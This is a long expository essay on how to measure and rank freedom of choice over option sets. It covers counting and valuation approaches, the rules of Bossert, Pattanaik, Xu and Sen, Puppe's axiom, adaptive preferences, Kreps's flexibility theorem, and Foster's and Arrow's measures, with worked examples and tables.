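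Valuations are more dangerous when the aim is to protect freedom. If an option that officials consider worthless has no weight, a ban on it takes away no freedom by their measure, and they don't have to justify it. They could forbid a style of dress or a religious rite that they saw no point in. Counting options, or measuring physical action, would at least register every ban as a loss, so the town council would have to give some reason for its law about hats. We could reduce the danger by using the valuations of the people affected instead of the officials'. But a law applies to many people, who may disagree about how much freedom it takes away.

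According to Garnett, the moderate position is to consider both specific and non-specific value. In a simple version, each option gets one point for being an option, plus a bonus that depends on how valuable it is:

$$F(A) = \sum_{x \in A} \bigl(1 + s\,v(x)\bigr).$$

Here $v(x)$ is the value of option $x$, and $s$ determines how much value matters compared with number. If $s$ is zero, only the number of options matters. The stronger our reasons for being neutral, the smaller $s$ should be. Carter has called such weights arbitrary, but Garnett disagrees, because people can argue about how strong those reasons are and in principle settle the question.

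Suppose great options have a value of 10, terrible ones have a value of 0, and $s$ is 0.1. Three great options then score 6 and three terrible ones score 3, which agrees with Sen. But seven terrible options score 7, so an agency required to maximise this total could still raise it by adding terrible options. Giving the basic point for variety instead of number would help, since ten methods of execution all have much the same result. Garnett thinks there is a good initial case for this. Someone who believes a blue car is the best way to travel, but might be mistaken, is better insured by having a train as the alternative than a red car. Garnett nevertheless defends keeping a component that simply counts liberties.

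When a policy affects many people, policymakers also have to weigh one person's freedom against another's. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, treats freedom as having an instrumental part, based on preferences, and an intrinsic part. He considers what value judgments this requires and explores how freedom can conflict with economic efficiency, where nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. Policymakers can notice such a conflict more easily if they report separately how many options people have and how good those options are. Reporting both would also prevent an agency from presenting the prisoner's nine extra ways to die as an improvement in his life, or a council from claiming that its ban had removed nothing.

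## Ranking option sets by one person's preferences

When one person has more options and another has better ones, we cannot tell who is freer from separate measures of number and quality. Several economists have proposed rules that combine the two. They measure quality by the preferences of the person choosing, so no official has to decide which options are worthwhile. But someone still has to decide how much weight to give number relative to quality, and a person's preferences may have changed because she lost the options she used to want.

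### Five rules for three careers

Jill prefers engineering (x) to teaching (y), and teaching to law (z). In *Ranking opportunity sets* (1994), Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu use axioms to derive four rules for ranking sets of options given preferences like hers. Three of the rules consider only how good a set's best option is and how many options it has.

The quality-first rule ranks sets by their best option and breaks ties by number of options. It places {x} above {y, z}, because Jill likes engineering more than anything in the larger set, and {x, z} above {x}, because their best options tie and {x, z} has more options. The number-first rule ranks sets by number of options and breaks ties by best option. It places {y, z} above {x}, but {x} above {y}, because those two sets are the same size and Jill prefers x. The agreement rule places one set at least as high as another only if it does at least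 as well on both criteria, so it does not rank {x} against {y, z}.

The fourth rule, leximax, compares the best option in one set with the best in the other. If they tie, it compares the second-best options, and so on. If one set runs out of options before the tie is broken, it ranks lower. Leximax ranks {x, y} above {x, z} because the person prefers teaching to law. The other three rules rank the two sets equally, since both have two options and engineering is the best in each.

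Sen proposed a fifth rule in his 1991 paper. As Foster explains it, set A ranks at least as high as set B if we can pair every option in B with an option in A that is at least as good, using no option in A twice. We can pair engineering with engineering and teaching with law, so {x, y} ranks above {x, z}. The rule does not rank {x} against {y, z}, because {x} has too few options to pair with both law and teaching, and neither of those is as good as engineering.

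| Which set ranks higher? | Quality first | Number first | Agreement | Leximax | Sen's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x} or {y, z} | {x} | {y, z} | unranked | {x} | unranked |
| {x, y} or {x, z} | tie | tie | tie | {x, y} | {x, y} |

The five rules rank Jill's other 19 pairs the same way. With more options their rankings differ more often, but even the incomplete rules rank most pairs. For five options with no ties, Foster reports that the agreement rule leaves about 10% of pairs unranked and Sen's rule about 15%. Set inclusion leaves 61% unranked.

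All five rules also rank Sen's great, terrific and wonderful options above the bad, awful and dismal ones. They give different results if we add a fourth bad option to the second set. The number-first rule then ranks the bad set higher, while quality first and leximax would rank the good set higher even against a million bad options. The agreement rule and Sen's rule no longer rank the two sets.

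Leximax and Sen's rule are closely related to weighted counting. If engineering has a weight of 4, teaching 2 and law 1, adding up the weights gives the leximax ranking of Jill's sets. Sen's rule ranks A at least as high as B when A's total is at least as large under every set of positive weights that gives better options more weight. It can't rank {x} against {y, z} because {x} has the larger total with weights of 4, 2 and 1, while {y, z} has the larger total with weights of 4, 3 and 2. Foster finds it curious that both rules satisfy Pattanaik and Xu's independence axiom, but they do so because an option added to both sets adds the same weight to each. Of Pattanaik and Xu's three axioms, the two rules violate only the singleton axiom.

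One could also trade off quality against number. Foster measures the quality of a set by counting the conceivable options that its best option beats or ties with, including itself, and considers averaging this figure with the number of options in the set. Suppose A has three options and a quality of 7, and B has four options and a quality of 5. A scores 5 and B scores 4.5. If we add an option with a quality of 8 to both, A scores 6 and B scores 6.5, which reverses the ranking. The average therefore violates even one-way independence. It also depends on how many inferior options we list as conceivable, since each one raises the quality of every option above it.

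The quality-first rule also violates one-way independence. It ranks {x} above {y, z}, but if we added a career that Jill liked even better than engineering to both sets, they would have the same best option, so the rule would rank the larger set higher. The other four rules in the table satisfy one-way independence.

### Freedom or well-being

Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu present their rules as rankings of well-being, which they take to depend on freedom and the quality of the best option. Foster treats the same rules as rankings of freedom. The difference matters most for the quality-first rule. Jill may well be better off with engineering alone than with a choice between teaching and law, but it is strange to say that engineering alone gives her more freedom, since it leaves her no choice.

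Ferreira and colleagues asked about this conflict in their survey. In one comparison, one patient's insurance covered three hospitals and another's covered a single hospital that was slightly better than all three. About 73% of respondents said the patient with three hospitals had more freedom, but 52% thought the single-hospital plan was better, while 29% preferred the three-hospital plan. When the three hospitals were much worse, 69% still said they gave more freedom, but 73% preferred the single-hospital plan. So most respondents ranked freedom by the number of hospitals but put quality ahead of number when they judged the whole plan.

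Respondents were more divided about whether quality matters when the number of options is equal. When each patient had one hospital and one hospital was clearly better, 42% said the patient with the better hospital had more freedom, as the number-first rule implies, and 55% said the patients were equally free, as Pattanaik and Xu's singleton axiom implies.

Under all five rules, any added option increases freedom, however bad it is. Even Sen's rule implies that a prisoner facing lethal injection gains freedom when he may choose burning instead. Foster notes that Sen later tried to avoid such results by counting a set as strictly freer only if its best option is also better. The survey gives Sen's original rule some support. When Ferreira and colleagues added a hospital rated 20% for staff and 30% for comfort to two good ones, most respondents (55%) said it increased freedom, 30% saw no difference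 and 15% thought it reduced freedom. 67% had said that freedom increased when the extra hospital was only slightly worse than the others, so respondents seem to care somewhat about quality even when asked only about freedom.

### Puppe's axiom

One can hold that options matter beyond the outcome they lead to without holding that every option matters. In *An axiomatic approach to 'preference for freedom of choice'*, Puppe (1996) proposes that every option set contains at least one option whose loss would reduce the person's freedom:

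$$\text{for every set } A \text{ there is an } x \in A \text{ such that } A \succ A \setminus \{x\}.$$

An option like this is called essential. For sets with one option, the axiom needs the convention that any option offers more freedom than none. Puppe and Xu state this convention in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*.

The axiom is weak because it requires only that at least one option be essential. If losing the injection would reduce the prisoner's freedom, the axiom allows that losing the stake would not. The best-option rule satisfies the axiom whenever the person has no ties in her preferences, because losing her favourite always makes the set worse.

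Suppose, however, that Jill likes engineering and teaching equally. Under the best-option rule, removing either one doesn't reduce her freedom, so neither is essential and the axiom fails. Potoms and Lauwers (2013), in *Ranking opportunity sets, averaging versus preference for freedom*, fix this by breaking ties according to the number of best options. Adding teaching to engineering then increases Jill's freedom, but adding law still doesn't. They show that the two rules share four axioms and differ only over whether two equally good options rank above one of them. They also describe a series of rules in which the first counts the best and second-best options, the next adds the third-best, and so on. The rule that counts every option is leximax.

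Puppe's axiom is less convincing when options are nearly identical. A commuter with a red car and a blue car might lose either one without losing much freedom, but losing both would matter a great deal. If we count groups of similar options, neither car is essential. Puppe and Xu acknowledge a similar objection about options that tie under every relevant preference, and note that allowing only preferences without ties avoids it. That works mathematically, but many commuters are indifferent to the colour of their car.

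Puppe and Xu also assume that an option that is essential in a set is essential in every subset that contains it. They argue that if an option contributes nothing to a small set from any point of view, it is hard to see how it could contribute to a larger one. Counting groups of similar options violates this condition too, as in the earlier case of the bicycle and the moped.

### Why an unchosen option should matter

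Foster raises a more basic objection to combining the number of options with a single preference ordering. If we know that Jill prefers engineering and will choose freely, we can predict that she will become an engineer. The quality-first rule still ranks {engineering, law} above {engineering}, although she is certain to turn law down. Foster thinks that departing from the best-option rule looks ad hoc without an account of how unchosen options benefit her.

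Someone who separates the extent of freedom from its value can answer that adding law increases the extent whether or not it benefits Jill. This is a good defence of counting, but not of the five rules, because extent alone gives no obvious reason to rank engineering alone above law alone. Leximax and Sen's rule have a further problem, because their rankings also depend on how good the rejected options are. They rank {engineering, teaching} above {engineering, law}, which is justified only if there is a reason why turning down teaching is better than turning down law. Foster answers that Jill may not yet know what she will prefer, but this gives up the assumption of a single known preference ordering.

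In November 2025, Fayard and colleagues proposed a measure that leaves the importance of unchosen options to the individual. Each option in what they call a capability set is again a combination of levels on dimensions of welfare. An option that is no better than another on any dimension adds nothing. Being able to hop to work adds nothing for someone who can walk there, for example. A function $v$ gives the value the person places on each combination, and a second function, $\phi$, which they call the freedom-sensitivity function, adjusts how much combinations of different value count. If $A^D$ contains every combination that some option in A matches or exceeds on all dimensions, the measure is

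$$\Phi(A) = \int_{A^D} \phi(v(a))\,da.$$

Their example has two dimensions, and $v$ adds up an option's levels on both. Set A has one option, (10, 3), with a value of 13. Set B has eight options, from (1, 8) to (8, 1), each with a value of 9. Set C has two options, (2, 10) and (5, 5), with values of 12 and 10. The best-option rule ranks A first, then C, then B. The new measure can rank any of the three first.

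| Freedom-sensitivity function | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\phi(v)=v$ | 195 | 204 | 210 | C, B, A |
| $\phi(v)=v^2$ | 1,540 | 1,302 | 1,476 | A, C, B |
| $\phi(v)=\sqrt{v}$ | 74.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 | B, C, A |

Squaring the values gives more weight to the best combinations, so it favours the set with the best single option. Taking square roots reduces the advantage of high values and favours the set with the wider range of options. The person's preferences over single options are the same in both cases, so those preferences alone can't determine which set offers more freedom.

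The measure does not really answer Foster. It lets a person say how much unchosen options matter to her, but gives no reason why they should. Fayard and colleagues also leave open how to find out anyone's $\phi$, and it is not clear what we could ask people to find it. If we asked them to rank sets by freedom and fitted $\phi$ to their answers, the measure would summarise their judgments about freedom, so we could not use it to check those judgments.

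### When preferences change to fit the options

Costella discusses adaptive preferences, which are a problem for any ranking that uses a person's actual preferences. A preference is adaptive if it changed because the option the person used to prefer became unavailable. Suppose Bob can become a doctor or a farmer, and prefers to be a doctor. A new government then bans every university that teaches medicine, so Bob can only farm, and in time he comes to prefer farming.

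Under the best-option rule, the ban made Bob less free if we judge by his old preferences. If we judge by his new ones, he is as free as he was before the ban, because farming is his best option either way. Bob seems to have regained his freedom by no longer wanting what the government took away.

The worry is older than the formal literature. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described liberty as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling one's desires. He withdrew this definition in the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969) because it implied that people could become freer by losing desires as well as by satisfying them. Under the original definition, a slave who wanted only what his master allowed would be free, and a tyrant could liberate his subjects by conditioning them to want less. Stoics and Buddhists have taught that losing a desire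 can be liberating, but Costella cites Carter's reply that liberals should not call this state freedom, because doing so could hide oppression.

Measures that ignore preferences do not have this problem, because the ban leaves Bob with one fewer option, and fewer physically possible courses of action, whatever he thinks of medicine. The five rules that combine number with quality also give the right answer here, because they rank {doctor, farmer} above {farmer} on either of Bob's preference orderings.

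They do less well when a government replaces an option instead of only removing it. Suppose the government closes the medical schools but opens clerical jobs, which Bob at first likes least. By his original preferences, all five rules rank {doctor, farmer} above {farmer, clerk}. But if he comes to prefer farming to clerical work and clerical work to medicine, the quality-first, number-first and agreement rules rank the two sets equally. Under leximax and Sen's rule, Bob is then freer than before, because his second-best option has improved.

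Many writers have responded by replacing a person's actual preferences with those it would be reasonable to have. Costella thinks this is unnecessary, because even Bob's new preferences are enough to show that he has lost something.

### Choosing as self-expression

Costella starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that people value choice partly because it lets them express themselves. Bob's decision to become a doctor shows what he cares about only if he could have done something else. For Foster, this is one reason an option can matter even if everyone knows Bob will reject it.

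According to Costella, a rejected option adds to a set's value for self-expression if and only if it meets three conditions, each of which compares it with the person's best option in the set.

1. The person can compare the two options overall. Bob can compare farming with medicine, but not with being the number nine.
2. The person is not indifferent between them. An Italian scholar may think espresso suits her as an Italian and an americano suits her as a scholar, and still be happy to let a coin decide. If so, Costella argues, she is not using the choice to express either identity.
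3. The option is not worse in every respect the person cares about. Nothing Bob cares about favours being beaten to death over living a fulfilling life, so turning down the beating expresses nothing that choosing the good life does not already express.

The second condition conflicts with Potoms and Lauwers's rule, under which adding a second, equally good option always increases freedom. The third implies, as Sen holds, that the option of burning at the stake adds no freedom for a prisoner who could choose lethal injection, provided that burning is worse in every way he cares about.

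Suppose Bob cares about healing people and working outdoors. Medicine scores 9 for healing and 1 for being outdoors, and farming scores 2 and 8. At first he gives healing a weight of 0.7 and the outdoors 0.3, so medicine scores 6.6 and farming 3.8. After the ban he reverses the weights, so medicine scores 3.4 and farming 6.2. He now prefers farming, but medicine is still better for healing people, so medicine still passes all three conditions. Whichever of his preferences we use, he had two options that contributed to his self-expression before the ban and has one afterwards.

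Costella argues that adaptive preferences generally work like this. The philosopher Ben Colburn and the economist Heinz Welsch, for example, describe people who adapt by changing how much weight they give each consideration, but not how each consideration ranks the options. Some other accounts support Costella's argument less straightforwardly. On Jon Elster's account, as Costella reports it, Bob would still choose medicine if he could. Costella defines a preference partly as a disposition to choose, so by that definition Bob's preference has not changed.

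The second condition produces an odd result if Bob adapts only halfway. When he gives healing and the outdoors equal weight, medicine and farming both score 5. If this makes him indifferent between them, medicine adds nothing to his self-expression, so the ban does not reduce it. Yet the ban does reduce it if he adapts a little more or a little less. Costella could reply that hardly anyone would choose a career by tossing a coin, and that someone who is torn between two options is not indifferent in her sense. That is plausible, but then we cannot tell from a tie in Bob's scores whether he is indifferent or torn.

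The third condition also has an awkward exception, which Costella discusses. Chris cares about sustainability, animals and good food, and prefers tofu noodles to steak on all three counts. He may still want steak on the menu so that he can refuse it. Costella replies that the steak helps him express himself only because other people would order it, and that it would add nothing in a society without meat lovers. But if the steak helps Chris in his own society, which has meat lovers, then an option can be worse in every respect and still add to self-expression, and we need to know other people's preferences as well as his to judge what the option adds.

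Costella claims that applying the conditions requires little more than a person's preferences. This is partly right, because we need to know only whether something Bob cares about favours medicine, not how each of his concerns ranks every career. But we can't learn even that from his preference for farming. His neighbour Ben may have the same preference ordering but have always found medicine worse than farming in every way. The ban would then reduce Bob's opportunities for self-expression but not Ben's. Costella says that for adaptive preferences we don't need to ask about a person's concerns, because the usual accounts guarantee that some of them still favour the lost option. To rely on this guarantee, we would have to know that Bob had adapted and Ben had not.

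The most serious difficulty arises when people's concerns change too. Suppose Bob also comes to believe that farmers do more for people's health than doctors, because the government's schools teach this. Medicine is then worse in both respects he cares about, so the ban no longer takes away anything that contributed to his self-expression. Costella calls such cases higher-order adaptation. Her example is a woman in a conservative society who considers a miniskirt worse than a long, modest dress in every respect. Costella accepts that having the miniskirt available may still add to the woman's freedom, and that her own proposal does not capture this. She regards it as a separate problem from adaptive preferences.

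The distinction is reasonable, but Costella's conditions probably don't show what Berlin's contented slave has lost. They show the loss only if he still sees something good about independence and has merely learned to value security more. A master could therefore make his slaves count as free by conditioning them more thoroughly.

The score on Fayard and colleagues' measure would fall in both cases, as long as the dimensions of welfare stay fixed. Removing medicine lowers the score under any values Bob might come to have, if medicine is better than farming on some dimension and has a positive level on all of them. But if healing people stays on the list of dimensions after Bob has stopped caring about it, the measure is no longer based only on his judgment of what matters.

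## Preferences a person may come to have

A career that Jill will turn down can still be worth keeping open if she does not yet know she will turn it down. Suppose she chooses a degree at eighteen and a career at twenty-two. One degree qualifies her only for engineering, and another qualifies her for engineering or teaching. She prefers engineering now, but her tastes may change by twenty-two, so she has a reason to take the second degree. This reason holds even if she becomes an engineer, just as a householder has a reason to buy fire insurance even in a year without a fire. This answers Foster's question about how unchosen options can benefit someone, but only if we replace Jill's single preference ordering with a list of orderings she may come to have.

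### Kreps's theorem

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose between option sets now and will pick one option from the chosen set later. He assumed that there are finitely many options and that the person's ranking of sets is complete and consistent. He added two axioms. Under the first, a set is at least as good as any set it contains. The second, which *Closure operators* (2022) calls ordinal submodularity, concerns options that add nothing:

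$$A \sim A \cup B \implies A \cup C \sim A \cup B \cup C \quad \text{for every set } C.$$

If law adds nothing to {engineering}, for example, it adds nothing to {engineering, teaching} either. The best-option rule satisfies both axioms. But the axioms also allow {engineering, teaching} to rank strictly above both {engineering} and {teaching}, which the best-option rule never allows.

Kreps proved that a ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when we can find a list $S$ of possible future tastes, and a utility $u(x,s)$ for each option $x$ under each taste $s$, so that the person ranks sets by

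$$V(A) = \sum_{s \in S}\,\max_{x \in A} u(x,s).$$

To score a set of options, we take the utility of its best option under each taste the person may come to have, and add up these utilities. Suppose Jill may come to value engineering at 4, teaching at 1 and law at 0, or engineering at 1, teaching at 3 and law at 0. Engineering alone scores $4+1=5$ and teaching alone scores $1+3=4$. If both are open, she can take engineering in the first case and teaching in the second, so the pair scores $4+3=7$. Law alone scores 0 and adds nothing to the score of a set that contains another career.

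Any such sum satisfies the second axiom. If B adds nothing to A's total, then under every taste A already has an option at least as good as anything in B, and this remains true when we add C to both sets.

To prove the converse, Kreps constructs the tastes from the ranking. He takes each set and adds every option that would not improve it. In Jill's case this produces {law}, {engineering, law}, {teaching, law} and the full set. Each of the first three defines a taste that any career outside the set would satisfy and no career inside it would. Either engineering or teaching satisfies the first taste, only teaching satisfies the second, and only engineering satisfies the third. With weights of 1, 1 and 2 on these tastes, {engineering, teaching} scores 4, engineering alone 3, teaching alone 2 and law alone 0, which is the same ranking as before.

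So Jill's ranking fits both a list of two tastes and a different list of three, and we can't tell from the ranking which list describes her. Nor can we tell how probable each taste is. We can read $u(x,s)$ as a utility multiplied by the probability of the taste, but a utility of 4 with a probability of a half contributes as much as a utility of 8 with a probability of a quarter. Sadowski (2013) points out in *Contingent preference for flexibility* that standard models of this kind can't separate people's tastes from their beliefs about which tastes they will have.

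Later writers used more information to narrow down which tastes a person may come to have and how probable each one is. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, let the options be lotteries, which makes the list of tastes unique but does not determine their probabilities. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, also use people's later choices from their sets, which are enough to determine the probabilities. These choices can also reveal that someone failed to foresee a taste she later acted on.

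Kreps's axioms do not even establish that a person is uncertain. If every new option always improves a set, A can tie with $A \cup B$ only when B contains nothing new, so the second axiom holds automatically. Counting, leximax, quality first and number first therefore all have a representation of Kreps's kind, although none of them refers to the future. For counting, we can give each option a taste that only it satisfies. *Closure operators* shows that if some tastes can also count negatively, every complete ranking of option sets has a similar representation. The axioms do exclude some measures of freedom, such as counting groups of similar options, where an option can add nothing to a small set but something to a larger one.

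Sher explains that the weighted attributes of Nehring and Puppe have the same mathematical form as Kreps's sum. We could get the same score for the commuter's train and red car by imagining one future in which she just wants a train, another in which she just wants a car, and so on. But a measure of variety requires a judgment about which attributes matter, whereas a measure of flexibility requires knowing what people may come to want, which is at least partly a factual matter. Someone who doesn't think chess is worthwhile can still predict that many people will want to play it.

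### Effective freedom

Foster uses a list of possible preference orderings, but no utilities or probabilities. Let $u_j(A)$ stand for the position of A's best option on ordering $j$, with higher numbers for better options. Set A offers at least as much effective freedom as set B when

$$u_j(A) \ge u_j(B) \quad \text{for every ordering } j \text{ on the list.}$$

One set of options offers strictly more freedom than another if it does at least as well on every preference ordering the person may come to have, and better on at least one. Adding teaching to {engineering} therefore increases Jill's freedom if she might come to prefer teaching, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

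This ranking can be useful even when the possible preferences conflict. Foster's example is Kamala, who judges Bollywood films by their dance scenes and fight scenes. On some evenings she wants dancing and would rather avoid fights, so she scores a film by its number of dance scenes minus its number of fight scenes. On other evenings she does the opposite. The scene counts below are invented to fit Foster's example.

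| Film | Dance scenes | Fight scenes | Score on a dance evening | Score on a fight evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 6 | 1 | 5 | −5 |
| x | 4 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| y | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| z | 1 | 4 | −3 | 3 |

Kamala's two tastes order every pair of films differently, so effective freedom can't rank any single film against another. But it can rank {w, z} above {x, y}, because she does better with {w, z} whatever her mood. On a dance evening she would pick w (5) from the first set and x (2) from the second. On a fight evening she would pick z (3) from the first and y (0) from the second.

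The four films form 15 option sets and 105 pairs of sets. Set inclusion ranks 50 of these pairs and effective freedom ranks 78. Most of the extra comparisons involve a set that contains both w and z. Such a set has the best film for each mood, so it does at least as well as any other set.

The same thing happens with political opinions if a citizen could only prefer one extreme or the other. A government that permits only the two extremes then gives her as much effective freedom as one that permits every opinion, which is the result van Hees objected to in measures of range. But if she might become a moderate, permitting a moderate opinion would make her freer, because it could turn out to be her best option. Effective freedom can therefore explain why the middle of the scale matters, provided that the list of possible preferences includes moderate ones.

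It also gives Sen the result he wanted for his great, terrific and wonderful options. Suppose everyone would prefer each of these to the bad, awful and dismal ones, but could have any preference within each group. A set with even one good option then offers more freedom than all three bad ones together, and adding bad options to it doesn't change how much freedom it offers. If a prisoner would prefer lethal injection to burning under every preference he might have, letting him choose burning as well gives him no more freedom.

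Effective freedom violates all three of Pattanaik and Xu's axioms, though it satisfies the one-way version of independence. For example, it does not treat all singletons as equal, because {great} ranks above {dismal} and Kamala's single films are unranked.

### Probabilities and timing

Kenneth Arrow thought that a concept of freedom needed a complete ranking to be usable. In *A Note on Freedom and Flexibility* (1995), which Foster describes, he gave each possible preference a utility function and a probability, and measured freedom by the expected utility of the best option:

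$$U(A) = \sum_j p_j\,u_j(A).$$

Here $u_j(A)$ is the utility of the best option in $A$ under preference $j$, and $p_j$ is the probability of that preference. Nehring (1999) later gave axioms for measuring sets this way.

If Kamala's moods are equally likely, Arrow's measure gives {w, z} a score of $(5+3)/2=4$ and {x, y} a score of $(2+0)/2=1$, which agrees with the ranking by effective freedom. Each film alone scores 0, so all the singletons tie. Arrow's measure also ranks {w, y}, with 2.5, above {y, z}, with 1.5, although effective freedom leaves these two sets unranked. This breaks one-way independence, because {w} and {z} tie, but adding y to both makes the first set rank higher.

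The additional comparisons depend on the probabilities and the scores. {y, z} ranks above {w, y} if the probability of a dance evening is below three eighths, or if the moods are equally likely but we double all the scores for fight evenings. By contrast, {w, z} ranks above {x, y} whatever the probabilities. Foster points out that, in general, one set ranks at least as high as another on Arrow's measure under all possible probabilities exactly when it offers at least as much effective freedom. If we are confident only that between 40% and 60% of Kamala's evenings are dance evenings, we can still rank {w, y} above {y, z}.

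To use Arrow's formula, we must also compare how much Kamala enjoys a film in one mood with how much she enjoys one in the other. Economists face a similar problem when they add up the utilities of different people. Puppe's *Individual freedom and social choice* compares combining a person's possible preferences to combining the preferences of voters. Effective freedom then resembles a rule that one policy is better than another only if no voter objects.

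All these calculations assume that Kamala knows her mood before she picks a film. Suppose instead that she has to book in advance. If the moods are equally likely, every film has an expected score of 0, so every set is worth 0 and extra films no longer help. If she is cautious and picks the film whose worst score is highest, she will choose y whenever she can, because its worst score is 0 while z's is −3 and w's is −5. Adding y to {w, z} now benefits her, although it added nothing when she could wait to learn her mood.

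In 2002, Sen proposed a stricter rule for choices people make before they know which preferences they will have. It ranks A at least as high as B only if A contains one option that is at least as good as everything in B under every possible preference. Effective freedom allows the best option to vary with Kamala's mood, but Sen's rule does not, so it can't rank {w, z} against {x, y}. It still ranks the three good options above the three bad ones, but it can't rank {great, terrific, wonderful} against {great, terrific} if a person might prefer either great or terrific, because no single option is certain to be at least as good as both. The rule therefore violates the principle that a set offers at least as much freedom as any set it contains, which seems too much to give up when people learn their preferences in time to act on them.

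### From one preference to every preference

Foster also extends effective freedom to a complete ranking by counting options. An option, whether or not it is in $A$, counts towards $A$'s score if $A$ contains something at least as good as that option under every preference the person might turn out to have. If $D(A)$ is the set of all such options, $A$'s score is $|D(A)|$.

The table gives the scores of Jill's seven sets in three situations. In the first, she is certain to prefer engineering to teaching and teaching to law. In the second, she knows that law is last but could come to rank either engineering or teaching first. In the third, any ordering is possible.

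| Option set | One certain preference | Law last, the others uncertain | Every preference possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| {engineering} | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| {teaching} | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| {law} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {engineering, teaching} | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| {engineering, law} | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| {teaching, law} | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first column reproduces the best-option rule. With a single preference ordering, $D(A)$ contains every option that ranks no higher than A's best option. The better A's best option is, the more options $D(A)$ contains, and nothing else affects the score.

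The last column reproduces the counting rule. If every logically possible preference is on the list, then for any option outside A, some preference ranks that option strictly first. A contains nothing as good under that preference, so the option is not in $D(A)$. $D(A)$ is therefore just A, and its score is $|A|$. So the rule that uses only preferences and the rule that ignores them are the two ends of a single family of rankings.

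If we know nothing about what people want, that justifies ranking sets of options by inclusion, but not by counting. When all preferences are possible, effective freedom can't rank {teaching} against {engineering, law}. Foster gets a ranking by giving one point to each option in $D(A)$. If we gave engineering three points and the other careers one each, the scores would still agree with set inclusion, but {engineering} would rank above {teaching, law}. Many people would find equal points the natural choice, but that choice doesn't follow from our ignorance of Jill's preferences.

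*Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) gives another argument for counting. If flexibility is the only reason for preferring one set to another, we should rank sets by inclusion. The paper proves that, of all complete rankings, counting leads to choices that are closest, in the aggregate, to choices based on inclusion. The equal treatment of options comes from the measure of closeness. If that measure ignores what the options are, and only one complete ranking is closest, then swapping the labels of two options can't change the ranking, so sets of equal size must tie.

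Arrow's formula also ranks sets by their number of options if all strict preference orderings are equally likely and an option's utility is the number of options it beats or ties with, including itself. With three careers, a single career is equally likely to be first, second or third, so its expected utility is $(3+2+1)/3=2$. In a set of two, the best option is the favourite two thirds of the time and the second choice otherwise, which gives $2\tfrac{2}{3}$. All three careers score 3. The second career adds twice as much as the third, so even in this case the formula supports ranking sets by number but not the idea that a set with twice as many options offers twice as much freedom.

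Basteck and Lojkine prove a result that does give the number of options a direct meaning. Suppose there are $m$ possible outcomes, a person can bring about $s$ of them, and every strict ranking of the outcomes is equally likely to be hers. The chance that she can get her favourite is then

$$\frac{s}{m}.$$

With ten possible outcomes, someone who can bring about four has a 40% chance of getting her favourite, and someone who can bring about three has a 30% chance. The larger menu also gives a better chance of getting at least one of her two favourites, about 67% against 53%. Basteck and Lojkine prove that one menu has at least as many outcomes as another exactly when it gives at least as good a chance of getting the favourite, one of the top two, one of the top three, and so on. This holds even if the two menus have no outcomes in common or belong to different people.

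They extend the first part of the result to menus that depend on what other people want. Suppose a parent is equally likely to have a choice of two or six of a city's ten schools. She can choose among four on average, and if her own preferences are random and independent of other people's, her chance of getting her favourite school is again 40%.

Real preferences are seldom spread so evenly. Suppose 60% of parents put the same school first. If we know nothing else about a particular parent, a guaranteed place at that school gives her a 60% chance of getting her favourite, while a free choice among the other nine gives her a 40% chance. Yet the counting rule ranks the choice among nine far above the guaranteed place. Treating all rankings as equally likely ignores what we know about parents, so it would be odd to call it neutral.

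Admitting every logically possible preference also affects how near-identical options are counted. Basteck and Lojkine count two outcomes as one if a person would be indifferent between them under every preference she could have. If no commuter could care about the colour of a car, a red car and a blue car count as one option, which partly answers the worry Pattanaik and Xu raised about their own theorem. But if a commuter might prefer blue even slightly, they count as two. Burning at the stake likewise counts as a separate option for a prisoner, because a preference for burning is logically possible.

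### Whether flexibility is freedom

One might object that all this measures how well a person can expect to do when her tastes are uncertain, not how free she is. Suppes made a similar complaint in 1987, when he wrote that ranking sets by the highest expected utility they contain eliminates the concept of freedom in favour of maximising utility. He considered this approach close to Kreps's.

The objection is strong against Arrow's formula. Suppose a friend always knows Kamala's mood and picks w or z for her accordingly. Her expected score is 4, the same as if she chose from {w, z} herself. Under the formula, she has no reason to mind who chooses. Sher observes that we want to choose for ourselves partly so that we can adjust to circumstances at the time, which someone who decides for us in advance can't do. But the friend in this example adjusts perfectly, and most people would still say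 that Kamala has less freedom when someone else picks her films.

In another of Sher's examples, Ann thinks she owes the government her loyalty, and everyone knows she would never criticise it. Being able to criticise it therefore has no flexibility value for her. If the government removed this option, her expected utility would stay the same, but many people would think that it had wronged her and made her less free. Sher therefore adds a second component to the measure, for the value of having access to certain options whether or not one would use them. The combined measure has the same mathematical form as Kreps's sum, so it ranks sets as if Ann might one day want to criticise the government.

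We can also defend effective freedom by asking what a person could get if she wanted something else, as Basteck and Lojkine do when they define menus. The list of preferences then doesn't have to predict what she will want. A contented slave may get everything he wants from a benevolent master, but he has little freedom, because he would not get something else if he wanted it. Likewise, however unlikely Ann is to want to criticise the government, she loses something when it takes away that option, because she could no longer criticise it if she wanted to.

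This seems a good answer to the objection, and it also explains why Berlin's tyrant can't make his subjects freer by conditioning them to want less. But it defends effective freedom better than it defends Arrow's measure, because if the likelihood of a preference is irrelevant to a person's freedom, there is no reason to weight preferences by their probabilities. In *Freedom and Social Choice*, Arrow (2006) described his support for the flexibility interpretation as mild.

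### Learning and changing one's mind

Another difficulty is that a person's future preferences may depend on her options, whereas the models so far treat the two as independent. Jill, for example, may find out whether she likes teaching only if she gets the chance to try it. Cote calls this the diagnostic value of options, meaning that they give people self-knowledge that helps them evaluate and choose better. If Jill tries a job for a month and then leaves, she may have learned what she wants from the next one.

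Kreps's formula can't capture the preferences a person may develop because of a new option if we keep the list of tastes fixed when we add that option. Someone who has only ever been able to teach may not realize that she could come to love engineering, so we will undervalue engineering if we rely on the tastes she can foresee. People with the fewest options are likely to be the worst at imagining what they would do with more.

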